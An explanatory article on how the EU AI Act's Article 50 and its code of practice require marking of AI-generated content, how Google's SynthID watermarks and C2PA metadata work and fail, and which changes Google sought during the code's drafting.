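# Google, SynthID and the EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content

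## What does Article 50 require, and what does the code of practice add?

Google makes AI systems that generate text, images, audio and video. It also runs platforms where such content circulates, such as YouTube, and sells advertising around it. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) now requires Google to mark what its systems generate so that software can recognise it as artificial. Google objected to much of the EU code of practice on how to do this while independent experts were drafting it. The argument was largely about how much a company must promise when the available techniques are imperfect. Google signed the final version in July 2026.

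Three texts bear on that argument, but only the Act is law. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has published non-binding guidelines that interpret Article 50. The code is voluntary and commits only the companies that sign it.

### The duty to mark

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the provision from the official consolidated text. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, for money or free of charge. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers based outside the EU,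 so Google is not exempt because its headquarters are in the US.

Marking and detectability are separate duties, so a company that embedded a perfect signal but kept the means of reading it to itself would meet only the first. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's side-by-side table of the Act, the guidelines and the code, reports that the Commission expects providers to make available a means of detection that gives human-readable results.

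The Act does not require a particular technique. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mentions watermarks (signals hidden in the content itself), metadata (information attached to the file), cryptographic proof of origin, logs and fingerprints, alone or in combination. The guidelines allow a provider to rely on just one of these if the result is good enough.

The next sentence of the paragraph requires the technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but the Act doesn't define these terms. According to Orrick's summary of the guidelines, a solution is effective if it can detect its own marks and so lets people identify AI-generated content. It is reliable if it accurately distinguishes such content from other content across many kinds of material, without missing marks or raising false alarms on human work. It is robust if it stays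 accurate under varying conditions. Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, notes that the code covers both everyday processing, such as taking a screenshot, and deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

Unlike the other requirements, interoperability can't be achieved by one company alone. Marks and detectors from different companies must work together, so that somebody with a suspicious picture need not try each company's tool in turn. Under the guidelines, providers should rely on publicly available, industry-standard detectors. Until such standards exist, a provider may use its own detector, a third party's or a shared one, but the Commission regards this as temporary. According to Slaughter and May, the interoperability requirements still have to be developed for everything except digitally signed metadata. The industry had therefore not finished building what the law requires when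 the duty took effect.

The same sentence limits this duty. Providers must meet the four criteria only "as far as this is technically feasible", and they may take into account the limitations of each type of content, the cost of marking it, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A company could cite any of these in its defence. The type of content matters because plain text in a chat window, for example, has no file to which metadata could be attached. On cost, the guidelines accept that an expense may be disproportionate to a small gain, and that weaker metadata marks may sometimes be enough for a system in a closed, controlled environment. The state of the art is a less secure defence because it changes, and a detection rate that was respectable in 2026 may look negligent a few years later.

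These limits qualify the sentence about quality, not the one before it, which requires outputs to carry a mark and be detectable. On a literal reading, a provider has much more room to argue about how good its mark has to be than about whether it must mark at all. The Commission has softened this a little, with a narrow exemption for some business-to-business and industrial uses.

The duty also has exceptions. It does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter what the user put in, or where the law authorises its use to detect or prosecute crime. The guidelines describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new or changing its meaning, style or intent. Spell-checking, noise reduction, minor cropping and red-eye removal qualify. Summarising a text does not,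 nor does rewriting it so that its style and meaning change, inserting a person into a photograph or synthesising a particular person's voice. Orrick's table lists converting a photograph between colour and black-and-white as a standard edit, but also as too substantial a change for the exception for insubstantial alterations. A company that builds AI tools into a photo editor has to work out which of those tools require a mark.

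Some outputs fall outside the duty. The European Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists source code, short sequences of letters or numbers, and data that passes between machines without any human seeing it.

### Marks for machines and labels for people

Paragraph 4 of the same article places a separate duty on deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system in a professional capacity. They must visibly or audibly disclose deep fakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The Commission's guidance on its labelling icons, which Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces, gives AI-generated videos of politicians as an example of deep fakes.

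Suppose an advertising agency uses a Google video generator to make a realistic clip of a minister announcing a resignation that never happened. Google, as the provider, must ensure that the clip carries a mark that a detector can find, which paragraph 2 allows to be wholly invisible. The agency, as the deployer, must clearly tell viewers that the clip is artificial, no later than when they first see it. The European Commission explains that Google's hidden mark alone does not meet the agency's duty, because people must be able to perceive the disclosure without any technical tool.

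Small changes to the example show how the two duties differ. If the clip is an obvious cartoon, it is not a deep fake, so the agency need not label it, but Google must still mark it. If the clip is part of an evidently satirical programme, the agency must still disclose that it is AI-generated, but in a way that does not spoil the work. If a private individual makes the realistic version for fun and posts it, the Act does not require that person to label it, unless the activity is a regular source of income. Where the person has no duty to label, the provider's mark may be the only sign of the clip's origin that the law requires, which is partly why its robustness matters.

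Google can have more than one role under Article 50. If it makes an advertisement for itself with its own generator, it is both provider and deployer. If YouTube only hosts the agency's clip, it has no duty under Article 50 for doing so, because the article covers only providers and deployers. The code encourages platforms to preserve the metadata on what users upload. Slaughter and May point out that if someone strips the mark from a deep fake and spreads it widely, it is still unclear how liability is divided between the company that made the generator and the platform that carried the deep fake.

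Article 50 applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots or image generators, and not to the underlying models. A firm that builds its own product on a Google model and sells it under its own name is therefore the provider of that product and must ensure its output is marked. The first draft of the code proposed strict obligations for companies that supply models, but the final version only encourages them to build in marking that firms using their models can rely on.

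### What the code adds

The code's legal basis is Article 50(7), which requires the Commission to encourage and facilitate codes of practice on detecting, marking and labelling AI-generated content. The Commission must then assess whether following such a code is enough to ensure compliance. If it finds the code inadequate, it may impose common rules through an implementing act. A company that stalled the drafting of the voluntary code would therefore have risked binding rules.

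Six independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The AI Office, the Commission body responsible for AI, organised the process, and more than 187 participants commented. Section 1 of the code covers marking and detection by providers, and Section 2 covers visible labelling by deployers. A company may sign either section or both. *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), by the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão, explains that a company must accept every commitment in a section it signs.

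The code uses "will" for measures that are mandatory for signatories, "encouraged" for recommendations and "may" for options. Under Section 1, signatories must, among other things, apply both signed metadata and a watermark to most content, offer a detector that is free of charge in most cases, and include a ban on removing marks in their terms of use. The code encourages fingerprinting, logging and a function that lets deployers add a visible mark. Forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI generation in unmarked content, are optional because the drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the Act's criteria.

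The Commission maintains that the code imposes no obligations beyond the Act. This is formally right, since signing is voluntary. But the guidelines let a provider use a single technique if it meets the four criteria, while the code requires signatories to use more than one for most content. The Commission would presumably answer that no single technique meets the criteria today, which is also the code's position. A company can dispute that technical judgement while accepting the law.

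Signing the code gives a company only limited legal protection. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they give no presumption of conformity, so an authority does not have to treat a signatory as compliant just because it signed. According to Morais Leitão, adherence is evidence of compliance, though not conclusive, and may be a mitigating factor in enforcement. Signatories get a more tangible benefit in procedure, because the European Commission has announced that enforcement against them will focus on whether they keep to the code.

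A company that declines to sign the code must still meet every requirement of Article 50. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, it must demonstrate compliance by "alternative equivalently adequate means", and the Commission warns that it may face more requests for information. The word "equivalently" suggests that authorities will compare a non-signatory's methods with the code, which would make the code a standard even for companies that reject it. This helps explain why the code was contested even though it is voluntary.

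### How the dates fit together

The AI Office called for participants on 4 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*, and the Commission held a public consultation the same month. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* dates the first draft to 17 December 2025. The European Commission's announcement of the second draft, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), is dated 5 March 2026.

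The European Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026, according to its notice *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, agreed a day later. The guidelines came out on 20 July. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026), a report in the marketing trade press, wrongly gives that date for both the code and the guidelines.

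The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the communication that accompanied the guidelines, approved their content but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready, and stated that they would apply only from then. By 5 November 2026, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered 23 of the 24 official languages and described the guidelines as adopted, but gave no date for formal adoption. This matters little for Google, because the guidelines are not binding and the Act applied regardless.

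Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus added a paragraph to the Act's transitional rules that delayed the marking and detection duty in paragraph 2 for some providers. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Lawmakers said this would give them time to adapt without disrupting the market. Generative systems launched after 2 August had to mark their output from the first day, and deployers had to label content from August. The marking duty has covered both old and new systems since 2 December 2026.

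### Who enforces the duty against Google

For most companies the enforcer is a national market surveillance authority, but Google is an exception. The amended Act gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group provides both. This covers Google's Gemini assistant, which runs on Google's own models. The AI Office has the same power over AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, a category that the EU's Digital Services Act defines and that includes YouTube and Google Search. This covers AI features within Search, for which the starting point is the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act already requires of large platforms.

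The Act defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission. The Commission, which organised the drafting of the code and judged it adequate, will also decide whether Google's marks satisfy Article 50. In Google's case, however, its authority covers only the corporate group. In the example of the minister's resignation, the AI Office would examine Google's hidden mark, and a national authority would examine the agency's label.

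The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The percentage gives the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million, including Google. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments to force a company to carry out a decision. Before it finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company may offer commitments, which the AI Office can accept and make binding. A company can be punished for breaking a binding commitment, but the promises in the code are enforceable only to the extent that Article 50 requires the same thing.

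## How do SynthID and C2PA mark content, and what can each one not do?

Google DeepMind, the company's research laboratory, developed Google's SynthID watermarks. For signed metadata, Google uses the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Watermarks and signed metadata fail under different conditions, which is a reason to combine them, as the code's two-layer marking does. Text is the hardest content to mark with either method, because it often has no file to hold the metadata and a sentence has much less room for a hidden signal than a photograph.

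### A watermark made of word choices

A large language model, like the one behind Gemini, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID's text watermark changes only how the software makes that draw and leaves the model unchanged.

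*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper in *Nature*, describes how SynthID marks text. The operator holds a secret number, called the key. For each new token, the software combines the key with the four preceding tokens to produce a seed, then uses the seed to compute a score of 0 or 1 for every token that might come next. The scores look random, but anyone who has the key and the text can recompute them.

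The software then chooses the next token of the response through a knockout tournament. In the paper's example, it draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs them at random and keeps the higher-scoring candidate in each pair, breaking ties at random. The four winners go into a second round with a new set of scores, and the two left after that go into a third, which decides the token.

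Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds. Running them literally would require more than a billion candidates for every token. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper that proposes a newer watermark, explains an equivalent calculation that works directly on the probabilities, raising those of high-scoring tokens round by round.

To check a text, the detector uses the key to recompute each token's score, then averages the scores. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, because its writer chose the words independently of the scores. Marked text should average higher. Checking takes little compute because the detector doesn't need the language model.

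With two candidates in each match of the tournament, each token comes up as often as the model's own probabilities imply, averaged over all possible seeds. The software also skips the watermark wherever a four-token context recurs within a response, since a repeated bias could make the text loop. Using more than two candidates per match makes the watermark stronger but the writing somewhat worse, and Google did not choose this setting for Gemini.

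### Why predictable text hardly carries a mark

A much simplified case shows where the method runs out. Suppose that there is only one round with two candidates, and that only two tokens could come next, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. If both draws produce the same token, there is no contest and the expected score is 0.5. The draws differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The winner then scores 1 unless both tokens happen to have a 0, so the expected score is 0.75. Overall, the expected score is

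0.5 + *p*(1 − *p*)/2.

If the two tokens are equally likely, this comes to 0.625. If one has a probability of 0.99, the value is about 0.505, because the two draws nearly always produce the same token, which leaves no choice for the tournament to make.

A detector can pick up such a gap more reliably in longer text. The code requires a watermark in free-form text (plain characters with no file format around them) above 200 tokens. At that length, the average score of unmarked text has a standard deviation of about 0.035. The evenly balanced kind of marked text, with an average of 0.625, is therefore three and a half standard deviations above 0.5, while the predictable kind, at 0.505, is only about a seventh of one above it. If the operator sets the threshold so that one unmarked text in a hundred triggers a false alarm, the detector would catch about nine in ten marked texts of the balanced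 kind but fewer than two in a hundred of the predictable kind. Predictable text would need nearly 130,000 tokens to stand out as clearly as balanced text does at 200. At 50 tokens, the gap for open-ended prose shrinks to 1.8 standard deviations.

More rounds help, because 30 of them yield 6,000 scores from the same 200 tokens, which lowers the standard deviation to about 0.006. But each round uses up some of the uncertainty that the next one relies on. In the balanced case, a second round would raise its expected score by about 0.109 instead of 0.125. In the predictable case, even 30 rounds would leave the average less than one standard deviation above 0.5. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that this loss from one round, or layer, to the next affects all existing layered watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities. It also finds that weakening each layer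 can improve overall detection, so SynthID's 2024 design probably isn't the best possible.

In real text, some words could easily be different and others are nearly fixed. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) gives two examples of prompts that leave little room for a mark: the question "What is the capital of France?" and a request to recite a Wordsworth poem. Dathathri and colleagues add that more advanced models tend to have fewer likely options for the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow them further. If so, the text watermark may get weaker as models improve, even if nobody attacks it, while the Act's standard rises with the state of the art.

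Editing weakens the mark for a different reason. Each seed depends on the four preceding tokens, so replacing one token also spoils the scores of the next four. The mark can survive a few such changes, and cropping leaves the scores in the remaining text largely intact, but a thorough rewrite or a translation replaces nearly every token. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) explains that developers can make the mark easier to detect by basing each seed on more tokens, but edits then damage it more easily.

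### What Google tested and what it released

Before deploying the text watermark, Google tested it on live Gemini traffic. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how users rated about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02 per cent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller controlled test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers that Gemma, Google's family of small open models, gave to 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference on any of five measures, including correctness and helpfulness.

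This is good evidence that the watermark does not spoil the product, which was the commercial worry, but it is weak evidence of how often a detector finds the mark in Gemini's text. Dathathri and colleagues measured detection on Gemma and on a similar model from the French company Mistral, using questions that call for explanations several sentences long, which suit the method. In those tests, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, SynthID detected more marked text than the best comparable scheme that also preserves quality. In May 2026, *TextSeal* still used SynthID as its state-of-the-art comparison.

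A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent may be fine for research, but a university that checked 1,000 essays written without AI would wrongly accuse about ten students. The detector can avoid some of these errors by returning no verdict when the evidence is weak, but this leaves more texts undecided.

To generate text faster, commercial systems often let a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. The *Nature* paper describes two versions of the watermark for these systems. One keeps the full speedup but may weaken the watermark, while the other preserves the watermark's strength but may slow the system down.

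Google released the text watermark as open source on 23 October 2024, the day the paper appeared. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and tools, added it to its Transformers software library. Google also published a reference implementation under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but its documentation, Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* (2024), says it is "not intended for production use". The release let developers mark the output of their own models and train a detector for the watermark. According to Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit*, the detector classifies text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain.

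The release did not include the keys behind Gemini's watermark, so outsiders learned how the method works but could not use the release to check whether a given text came from Gemini. Each developer has to choose its own keys, keep them private and train a detector on its own samples. Hugging Face recommends using at least 10,000 samples.

### Images, audio and video

Pictures have far more room for a watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of neural networks. The encoder slightly alters the pixels of a finished picture, and the decoder produces a score for whether the mark is present. The developers train the decoder to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones while limiting how visible the encoder's changes are. During training they also crop, compress and otherwise alter the pictures, so that the encoder learns to produce marks that survive these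 changes.

Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any of its current or future image generators, and one detector can cover them all. However, marking slightly changes every picture. Nearly uniform images, slow gradients and drawings with few colours are hard to mark invisibly, so the developers can choose to leave them unmarked. Metadata could still identify these pictures as AI-generated.

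The mark can also carry a payload, a short hidden message that shows, for example, which company's system made the picture. SynthID-O, the variant Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image. The decoder detects the mark and reads the payload separately, so it may recognise a badly damaged picture as marked without recovering the whole message.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs, altered in 30 everyday ways such as rotation, compression, filters and added text. They set the detection threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, averaged over the alterations at their most severe. The decoder found 99.98 per cent of the marks when the strength of each alteration varied at random, compared with 90.62 per cent for the best rival. At maximum strength, the rates were 99.72 and 83.37 per cent. Combinations of alterations at maximum strength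 were the hardest, with 98.06 per cent for SynthID-O and 55.96 per cent for the best rival. Human raters who looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures also found the smallest difference with SynthID-O.

These are strong results, but they come from the system's developers and concern the partners' variant, not the one Google uses in its own products. The alterations tested imitate ordinary use, not deliberate attacks. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent matters at scale, because a platform that screened a million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about a thousand. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to PPC Land.

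The paper separately discusses attackers, who may want to remove a mark so that a generated picture passes as real, or forge one so that a genuine photograph looks artificial. Someone embarrassed by a photograph could use a forged mark to discredit it. Other attackers may try to copy the networks or extract secret keys. These attacks are harder for someone who can only submit pictures and see the results than for someone who has the decoder, or has the same picture with and without its mark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale.

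This helps explain why Google answers the public's queries through its own services and has not published the image decoder. Even supplying the system to other companies increases the risk, because they see pictures before and after marking. Google DeepMind's product page, *Google SynthID*, now lists OpenAI among the partners. Keeping the decoder private is hard to reconcile with the Act's interoperability requirement, because attackers would have much more to study if every company could run every other company's decoder. Gowal and colleagues leave for future work marks that anyone could verify through cryptographic signatures.

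Outside Google, Omidi, Dong and Wang find that the text watermark has weak robustness (*Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*). PPC Land reports one researcher's unreplicated claim that outsiders can remove or forge the image watermark.

For audio, SynthID converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how its frequencies change over time, and adds the mark to it. Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) states that the mark should survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed, and that the detector can find it in parts of a track. For video, SynthID marks the pixels of every frame using a technique derived from its image watermark. Google's announcements of the audio and video marks give no detection rates, so there is less public evidence that they work than there is for the image mark.

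Content may be AI-generated even if a detector finds none of these watermarks. It may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or it may have lost its mark.

### What a C2PA manifest records

C2PA (2024) announced on 8 February 2024 that Google had joined its steering committee, whose other members included Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Sony. The coalition's standard can record much more than a watermark can. Its basic unit is the manifest, which C2PA also calls a Content Credential.

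For the advertising agency's clip of the minister, the generator's software would first write assertions, which are statements such as that an AI system created the clip. It would then compute a hash, a short value derived from the file's data that changes if the data change. It would list the assertions and the hash in a claim and sign the claim with a private cryptographic key. A certificate links that key to a named organisation, using the same certificate technology that secures websites (C2PA, 2025).

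A viewer's software can then recompute the hash, check the signature and see whether the certificate leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. The signature no longer matches if someone rewrites the assertion to say that a camera recorded the clip, and the hash no longer matches if someone changes the minister's face. Neither check shows that the original assertions were true, so the viewer has to trust the signer for that. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, limits validation to whether the assertions belong to the content, have the correct form and are free from tampering.

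C2PA's weak point is that the manifest is attached to the file. When a user uploads a video, the platform often re-encodes it for smaller screens or slower connections, which produces a file that looks much the same but contains new data. Software that does not support C2PA may leave the manifest out of the new file. If it copied the old manifest across, validation would fail because the manifest's hash describes the old data. A platform that supports the standard can sign a new manifest that records the conversion and refers to the old one. A screenshot also loses the manifest, because it captures only what is on the screen.

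Anyone can also delete a manifest on purpose. The signature exposes false entries, but it can't show that a manifest was removed, because the file then looks like the many files that never had one.

C2PA can sometimes use a watermark to recover lost metadata. The generator's operator can keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and put a reference to it in an invisible watermark. If the file loses its manifest, a detector can read the watermark and retrieve the copy. A payload of 136 bits is far too small for a manifest but large enough for an identifier. Recovery works only if the watermark survives and someone maintains the repository.

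Free-form text normally has no place to embed a manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, works around this by encoding the manifest in invisible characters within the text. Constable and Hadley (2026) argue in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee behind the Unicode character standard, that the characters are valid but this use of them breaks Unicode's rules. The invisible characters are meant to persist when someone copies and pastes the text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. But a program that strips unexpected characters would delete the manifest, and so would retyping the text. The statistical watermark therefore remains the more natural choice for most chatbot output, although it works poorly on the short, factual answers that chatbots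 often give.

The main weaknesses differ by type of content:

| Content | SynthID watermark | Its main weakness | C2PA metadata | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form text | Pattern in the choice of tokens | Faint in short or predictable text; fades with rewriting or translation | No file to hold it; invisible characters as a workaround | The workaround conflicts with Unicode's rules |
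| Images | Small changes to pixels | Harder to protect if others hold the decoder | Manifest in the file | Screenshots and many uploads remove it |
| Audio | Changes to the spectrogram | No detection rates in Google's announcement | Manifest in the file | Conversion to another format can remove it |
| Video | Small changes to every frame | No detection rates in Google's announcement | Manifest in the file | Re-encoding by a platform can remove it |

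## What did Google ask for while the code was drafted, and what did it get?

Google's objections to the second draft became public through Germany's lobby register, where organisations that lobby the federal parliament or government list the papers they send. Google Germany's entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists a 29-page paper the company sent to the federal digital ministry on 1 April 2026. The paper appears under a heading about copyright, and every page is marked "Attorney-client privilege".

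In its covering note, Google calls the paper its current assessment of the second draft. The paper is addressed to the code's chairs and the AI Office, and the deadline for comments had passed two days earlier. Google still had reason to write to a national ministry, because member states had a say in the drafting through the AI Board, as *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains.

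Google had also commented on the first draft, and its April response repeats some of those comments. It had argued that Article 50(2) covers AI systems and not their underlying models, that the Act requires no detection tools, and that signed manifests would slow down large systems and take up storage. It had also wanted robustness to mean surviving ordinary processing, such as compression and resizing. By the second draft, the experts had made several of the disputed duties voluntary, including marking at the level of the model and a function that lets deployers add visible labels. Google welcomed this but wanted both provisions deleted.

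The response does not mention the European Commission consultation that ended on 9 October 2025, or extra time for systems already on the market. The covering note discusses the Digital Omnibus only to oppose a change to the rules on cookie consent.

Google supported the code's aim of limiting harm from deceptive content, but it raised 15 issues and proposed a change for each. It warned repeatedly that excessive demands would deter companies from signing. That warning was its main leverage, because a voluntary code would have achieved little without the large AI companies. But the leverage was limited because the Commission could have responded to a failed code with binding rules.

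### One layer of marking or two

The second draft required at least two layers of marking, and Google asked for one. It argued from the wording of Article 50(2), which requires marking in "a machine-readable format", in the singular. This is weak evidence, because requiring a format does not rule out a second one, and the next sentence of the Act uses the plural "technical solutions".

Google's better argument was that the Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as technology and cost allow. On that reading, a single mark that is as good as current technology permits should be enough, even if it has weaknesses. In Google's view, the drafters had treated these qualified criteria as absolute and then prescribed a second layer of marking because a single mark could not meet them.

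Bontcheva and colleagues had already written in a recital of the draft that no single technique yet meets all four criteria. The weaknesses of Google's own tools support this conclusion. Any conforming tool can read C2PA metadata, but a screenshot removes it. SynthID's image watermark survives most everyday editing, but Google keeps the decoder private. If a company can combine the two marks at a reasonable cost, the combination is what the state of the art allows, and the Act's qualifications no longer excuse using only one.

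That leaves cost. Google mentioned delays, storage and possible interference with video playback, but gave no figures.

Google had a stronger complaint about the draft's route back to a single layer. A provider could use one technique in future if it proved, with independently verified benchmarks, that the technique performed at least as well. Google asked whether that meant as well as any two existing techniques or as well as the best possible pair. The final code, which the European Commission published in June, still does not specify which. But it makes the route more usable by letting companies rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities can review, until recognised benchmarks exist.

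The final code keeps two-layer marking for images, audio, video, and text inside files such as PDFs. It allows a single layer for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, and for certain physical products whose output cannot leave a closed environment.

For free-form text, the remaining layer is a watermark, which signatories must apply to anything longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The second draft had exempted "very short text" where watermarking was unreliable, but gave no number. The new threshold is clearer, but a provider can no longer argue, as it might have under the draft, that a predictable answer of 300 tokens is too short to mark reliably. It must now mark that answer, although a detector may well miss the watermark.

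In the final text, the European Commission acknowledges that watermarks in free-form text may be less reliable. It therefore lets signatories limit access to the detector for these watermarks to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Signatories may keep this restriction only until better methods become the state of the art. The drafters also expect the 200-token threshold to fall as watermarking improves.

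### Must a provider supply a detector?

Google argued that the Act requires content to be "detectable" but does not oblige anyone to offer a detection tool. It pointed out that the relevant recital only allows codes to support arrangements for making detection accessible. Google is right that the article does not mention a tool, but its reading leaves the word "detectable" with little practical effect, and the Commission later took the opposite view in its guidelines.

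Google made a stronger case about how detectors present their results. The drafters based the duty to present results clearly on Article 50(5), which requires certain information to reach people no later than their first exposure to the content. But someone who submits a picture to a detector has already seen it, so the provision fits labels and notices much better than detection results. The final code still relies on it.

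Google's other objection was about security. Someone who wants to remove the watermark from a generated picture can make a small change, submit the picture to a public detector, keep the change if the detector's confidence score drops, and repeat. The score makes this much easier because it shows whether each change helped, whereas a plain yes or no reveals little until the watermark is nearly gone.

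Google therefore asked that any detectors the code still required report only "Detected / Not Detected". The final code drops the confidence indication, but results must still state, where feasible, whether they rest on metadata, a watermark or another technique. The code also encourages companies to limit the number of queries, which slows this kind of attack. Google already lets the public check content for SynthID through its own services, so it evidently considers the risk manageable when it controls the terms.

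Google also feared having to maintain a detector after it had become insecure or obsolete. Under the final code, a company may retire a detector if it provides a replacement that works at least as well and can read the old marks. If it retires a detector without replacing it, it must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still check older content.

The drafters dropped a requirement that detectors run locally or on servers in the EU. Google had argued that EU data protection law applies wherever the servers are, and that the rule would keep leading detectors out of Europe. Detectors must still be free, except that companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use. Google is too large to qualify for that exception.

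### Secret watermarks and shared tools

Google also argued that closed, proprietary watermarks can be more secure because attackers find them harder to analyse and reverse-engineer. It wanted robustness to come first where interoperability would weaken a mark. It asked the drafters to delete the duties to help develop a common interface for different companies' detectors and to help the Commission build a shared repository of information about watermarks.

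The security argument is sound for images, for the reasons Google DeepMind's researchers give. It is weaker for text, because Google has published its text watermarking method and keeps only the keys secret. However, outside researchers have since reported weaknesses in that method, which gives the argument some support for text too.

But the second draft did not generally require companies to hand over their detectors. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, the repository would hold publicly readable watermarks and the addresses of metadata stores and detectors. Companies would have had to share the information needed for detection only if they used asymmetric watermarks, which are designed to let others read a mark without being able to create one. The common interface could have passed queries to detectors that each company still controlled. Google's concern about trade secrets was therefore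 somewhat overstated, although the interface might have given attackers another way to probe its detector.

The Act lists the four criteria without ranking them. The draft code called on companies to strive for the "highest possible" level of each, and Google objected that improving one can worsen another. The drafters accepted this point but did not put robustness first. The final code calls for the "best possible balance" and applies the criteria to all of a company's marks together. It also replaces the duty to build a common interface with a choice of interoperability solutions, due in February 2027. The chosen solution must not make other watermarks less robust.

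Google also wanted to be judged on how well marks withstand common processing, not deliberate attacks. It argued that nobody can guarantee resilience because all machine-learning systems are vulnerable to attack. But the draft required companies to assess resilience, not guarantee it. Google also used the threat of attack to justify secret watermarks and limited detectors, and that threat is a good reason to measure how well marks resist attack. The final code keeps the tests of resistance to attack, though it no longer prescribes the attack success rate as a measure.

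### Who may supply the marks

Many AI companies will use somebody else's watermark instead of developing their own. The second draft allowed signatories to do this only if the supplier had signed the code and shown the authorities that its tools complied. Google objected that this condition would turn a voluntary code into a certification scheme. It argued that suppliers outside the code would lose customers, investment might fall, and signatories would depend on a few techniques whose defects could affect everyone. It was also unclear how the rule would apply to C2PA, which is a coalition rather than a single supplier.

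Under the restriction, the supplier's commitment would have given some assurance to the authorities and to small companies that buy a watermark but may be unable to test it properly. Google answered that the Act already makes each provider responsible for using marks that meet the four criteria. This is persuasive, because a company remains responsible for the output even when it buys the tool from somebody else.

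Google does not mention SynthID in its response, but it had a direct commercial interest in this rule. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's transparency work. If Google had refused to sign, the rule could have prevented signatories from using SynthID, which would have put pressure on Google to sign and weakened its threat to stay away. If it had signed, the rule would have protected it from rival suppliers that did not. Google therefore had reasons both to oppose the rule and to support it, and the competition argument has merit regardless of who makes it.

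The final code removes the restriction on suppliers and leaves responsibility with the signatory. It keeps a narrower condition, under which a company that builds on someone else's model or marking tool may rely on the supplier's test results only if the code's testing requirements are met.

### Visible labels and voluntary practice

Google objected to the rules for visible labels in Section 2 for similar reasons. The second draft set a minimum contrast ratio and required labels to be fixed to the content and, where feasible, to stay attached when it was shared. It also called for repeated labels during longer videos. Google argued that the Act requires disclosure only by the first exposure, that repeated labels would obstruct live broadcasts and small screens, and that irritated users would move to content without labels. It also wanted more freedom for creative works and no requirement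 to document that a person had reviewed a text. The final code drops the contrast ratio, accepts overlays that appear to be on the content, and only encourages companies to keep labels attached as content spreads. It still calls for repeated labels in videos where possible. Most companies that rely on human review need a written policy, but they don't have to document each review.

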